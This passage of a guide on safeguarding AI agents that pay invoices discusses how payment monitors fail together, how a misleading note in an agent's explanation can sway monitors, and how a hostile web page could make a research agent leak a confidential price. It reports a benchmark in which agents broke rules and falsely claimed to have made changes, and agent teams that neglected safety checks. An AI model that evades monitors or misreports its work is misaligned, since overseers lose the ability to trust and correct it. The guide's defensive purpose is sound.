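| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second model added much less protection than its own miss rate suggested, because both models tended to miss the same actions. Choosing a judge from another company gave no clear advantage. The fixed rules worked better alongside a model, although Yang had too little data to establish that the rules' errors were independent of the model's.

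However, the fixed rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a mostly cloud-computing set that they were not designed for. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the additions caught nothing that the original rules and three models together had missed. A company should therefore judge a new layer by what it catches that the existing layers miss. The test included no attacker who adapted to the checks, so the 1.3% could be much higher under such an attack.

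A shared data source can make monitors fail together, just as a shared model can. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested 12 monitors on simulated supplier payments. Each monitor paired one of four small models with one of three sources, which were the invoice email, the company's supplier record and the supplier's website. A forged source fooled only the monitors that read it, apart from rare stray errors. Three monitors that all read the same forged invoice therefore offer little more protection than one.

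The monitors had a different weakness that an attacker could use to block a correct payment. They all read the agent's explanation for the payment, and a misleading note in that explanation could make monitors from several model families reject the payment. Hiding the explanation from the monitors removed almost all of this effect.

Zanolini compared two ways of combining the monitors' 12 decisions. One rule approved a payment if the monitors in favour had read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of frauds. In one attack, though, the only two monitors that still approved the correct payments had both read the invoice, so no way of combining the decisions could have handled both that attack and a forged invoice. Adding ordinary software that compared the payment with the supplier record solved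 the problem for every attack tested.

For the invoice agent, this supports using fixed software to compare account numbers and amounts, and models for less structured questions. Zanolini acknowledges that if all three sources were structured records, three such programs would be enough without any model. But these checks assume that the request is legitimate, and the renewal could match every record even if nobody wanted it.

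### How to find shared weaknesses

Staff can start by listing the model, credentials, data sources and administrator that each control depends on. Anything listed for more than one control is a possible shared weakness.

| Shared part | Controls that could fail together | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier database | The verified-account check, the approver's summary and the phone number for checking changes | Keep verified accounts and phone numbers in a separate record |
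| The model | The agent, the injection detector and the automated reviewer | Check payments with fixed rules |
| An administrator's credential | The payment caps, the approval rules and the logs | Use separate accounts, and require two people for changes |

The phone number is easy to overlook. If an attacker can change both the account and the phone number in Harlow's record, the employee who calls to check the new account will reach the attacker.

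Next, staff should break each shared part in a test system and see which controls still work. For instance, they could add a false account to the supplier database and request a payment to it. If the payment goes through, both account checks depend on that database and should count as one control.

Staff should also run the same harmful actions past each check separately. If the proportion that both checks miss is well above the product of their individual miss rates, the checks probably share a weakness. Staff should count an action that a check refers to a person as caught only if somebody will review it. Yang found that counting such referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five conclusions about which checks were useful.

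### When several agents share the work

A company might use separate agents to read invoices, match orders and prepare payments. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

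With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a company can't use tests of one agent, or tests of the team on another task, to predict how safe the team will be.

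The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice harmful results or try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap across the models. The researchers only observed the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The link was also weaker in the news task.

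Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was for the manager agent to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any part of it. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level, although Opus 4.6 still had an 8-point gap on the news task. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family.

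An invoice team could likewise have a lead agent that checks each finished batch against the orders and can hold any payment. The lead should not be able to send payments or edit supplier records. In the experiment, the lead could change any file, but here that would let an attacker who fooled it control the whole workflow. The lead is also only a model, so the payment service's limits have to stay in place, and each action still needs a human owner.

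### Who is responsible for what?

Diffusion of responsibility can affect people too. The model provider may assume that the company will block bad payments, while the company assumes that the provider has made the model safe. The duties could be divided as follows:

| | Model provider | Company that runs the harness | Business owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Trains the model to resist injection and publishes test results | Sets up credentials, limits and logs, and tests them | Defines the task and the largest acceptable loss |
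| During use | Announces model changes | Watches for alerts and keeps the stop procedure working | Provides trained approvers and reviews exceptions |
| After an incident | Investigates the model's behaviour | Stops the agent and revokes its access | Contacts suppliers and decides when the agent can restart |

The invoice agent's owner may run the harness itself or use an outside platform. According to OpenAI, an outside platform should secure its service, keep customers' data separate and protect any credentials it stores. The customer still decides what the agent may access and which actions need approval, and remains responsible for the outcome. If the customer runs the connection to its own payment system, it is responsible for that connection even when an agent on the platform starts the payment. The customer should also find out in advance what evidence the platform can provide after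 an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum also includes the outside services that agents use, such as merchants' websites, because they may be able to detect the limits of an agent's authority. The company's bank could similarly enforce the daily cap itself, so the cap would still apply if an attacker took over the company's payment service.

Some duties need checks by both the model provider and the company using the model. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one set of tests, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field that recorded the model used for each call. Providers should make such substitutions visible, and companies should log that field and raise an alert when it changes.

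### Releasing the agent in stages

The controls in the main table are for the last of four stages. In the first three, the agent has less authority and the company collects evidence.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | Events that reverse the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Match invoices and report the result | Agrees with clerks on 98%† of 500† invoices, with every difference explained | Any access outside its permitted records: suspend the agent |
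| Drafts | Prepare payments for a person to release | 1,000† correct drafts in a row; every control and stopping test passed; approvers reject at least 18 of 20† fake requests | A draft with an attacker's account: return to read-only |
| Small payments | Pay up to $500† each and $2,000† a day | Three months† without a wrong payment; new attack tests passed; the owner accepts the next stage's maximum loss | A wrong payment, missing record or failed control test: return to drafts |
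| Wider authority | Pay up to $5,000† each and $20,000† a day | Repeat tests after each change | The same events: return to drafts; a payment to an unverified account: return to read-only |

A low payment limit reduces the possible loss from errors that a good record can't rule out. After 1,000 correct drafts, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, or three wrong payments in every 1,000. Those three would cost at most $1,500 with a $500 limit, but up to $15,000 with a $5,000 limit. Attacks need their own tests, because a clean record is little evidence of how the agent would handle them.

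A company can collect some evidence before it turns the agent on. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) used a large company's purchase and payment records to estimate how reliable an agent would be and how much human oversight it would need. Even when the records covered most situations, they sometimes gave little guidance about the correct next step. A company deploying an agent could send invoices in those situations to a person from the start.

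The evidence should come from the ledger, not from the agent's own reports. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), 918 runs broke a rule, and in 290 of them the agent falsely claimed to have made a change. In the same tests, good conduct in one kind of work did not predict good conduct in another, so a company shouldn't let an agent skip the draft stage for invoices just because it handled expense claims well.

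Passing a test once is also weak evidence. In Rupawalla's single-turn banking tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 55% of attempts but completed only 8 of the 25 tasks on all eight attempts.

When the company changes the model, it can first give the new version a small share of the invoices and have a person release every payment. It should keep the last approved model and rules ready so staff can switch back quickly.

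### What do companies report?

Most published accounts of controls in daily use concern coding. Vorwerck describes three companies that use Anthropic's auto mode. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands and leaves the rest to the automated reviewer. Gusto also sends its agents' tool requests through a gateway that restricts them. One of its teams found that the reviewer had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, and a manager there says the company trusts it because of monitoring and fairly standard workflows.

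All three companies combine several kinds of control, as the invoice table does. But the accounts don't include how much the controls cost, what share of blocks were mistaken or how many dangerous actions got through. For finance, the best evidence comes from simulations such as *Bank-World*, and Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. The small-payments stage is defensible only because fixed software and staff still supervise the agent.

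### A lighter set for a research agent

Suppose another agent reads public web pages about possible suppliers and writes a report for one employee. It can't access company records, send messages or change anything. It wouldn't need most of the invoice agent's controls.

| Control | Research agent |
| --- | --- |
| Payment caps, verified accounts and the two-day hold | Drop |
| Approval gates | Drop |
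| Alerts that wake someone | Drop, and review the log weekly† |
| Separate account | Keep, with no access to company systems |
| Sandbox | Keep |
| Network limits | Loosen to allow publicly indexed pages |
| Ceilings on use | Keep, such as 100† pages and $5† per report |
| Log | Keep a list of the pages it read |
| Tests | Keep those for hostile pages, and add some with unreliable information |
| Owner | Keep |

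The Frontier Model Forum describes a "logged out" mode in some products, which lets an agent work without the user's credentials. This suits the research agent because a malicious page can't make it disclose data it never had.

The employee can still be misled. Khoo and colleagues list unreliable websites among the risks for their hypothetical research agent, and false information about a supplier's finances could lead to a bad contract. The agent's report should link to its sources, and the employee should open the important ones before deciding.

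The lighter set is no longer enough if someone lets the agent read the company's existing contracts to make its reports more useful. The agent still can't change anything, but a hostile page could now make it leak a confidential price by visiting a web address that contains it. Before granting that access, the company should restrict the agent to a short list of approved sites, or have one agent read the contracts and another search the web, with nothing confidential passing to the second.
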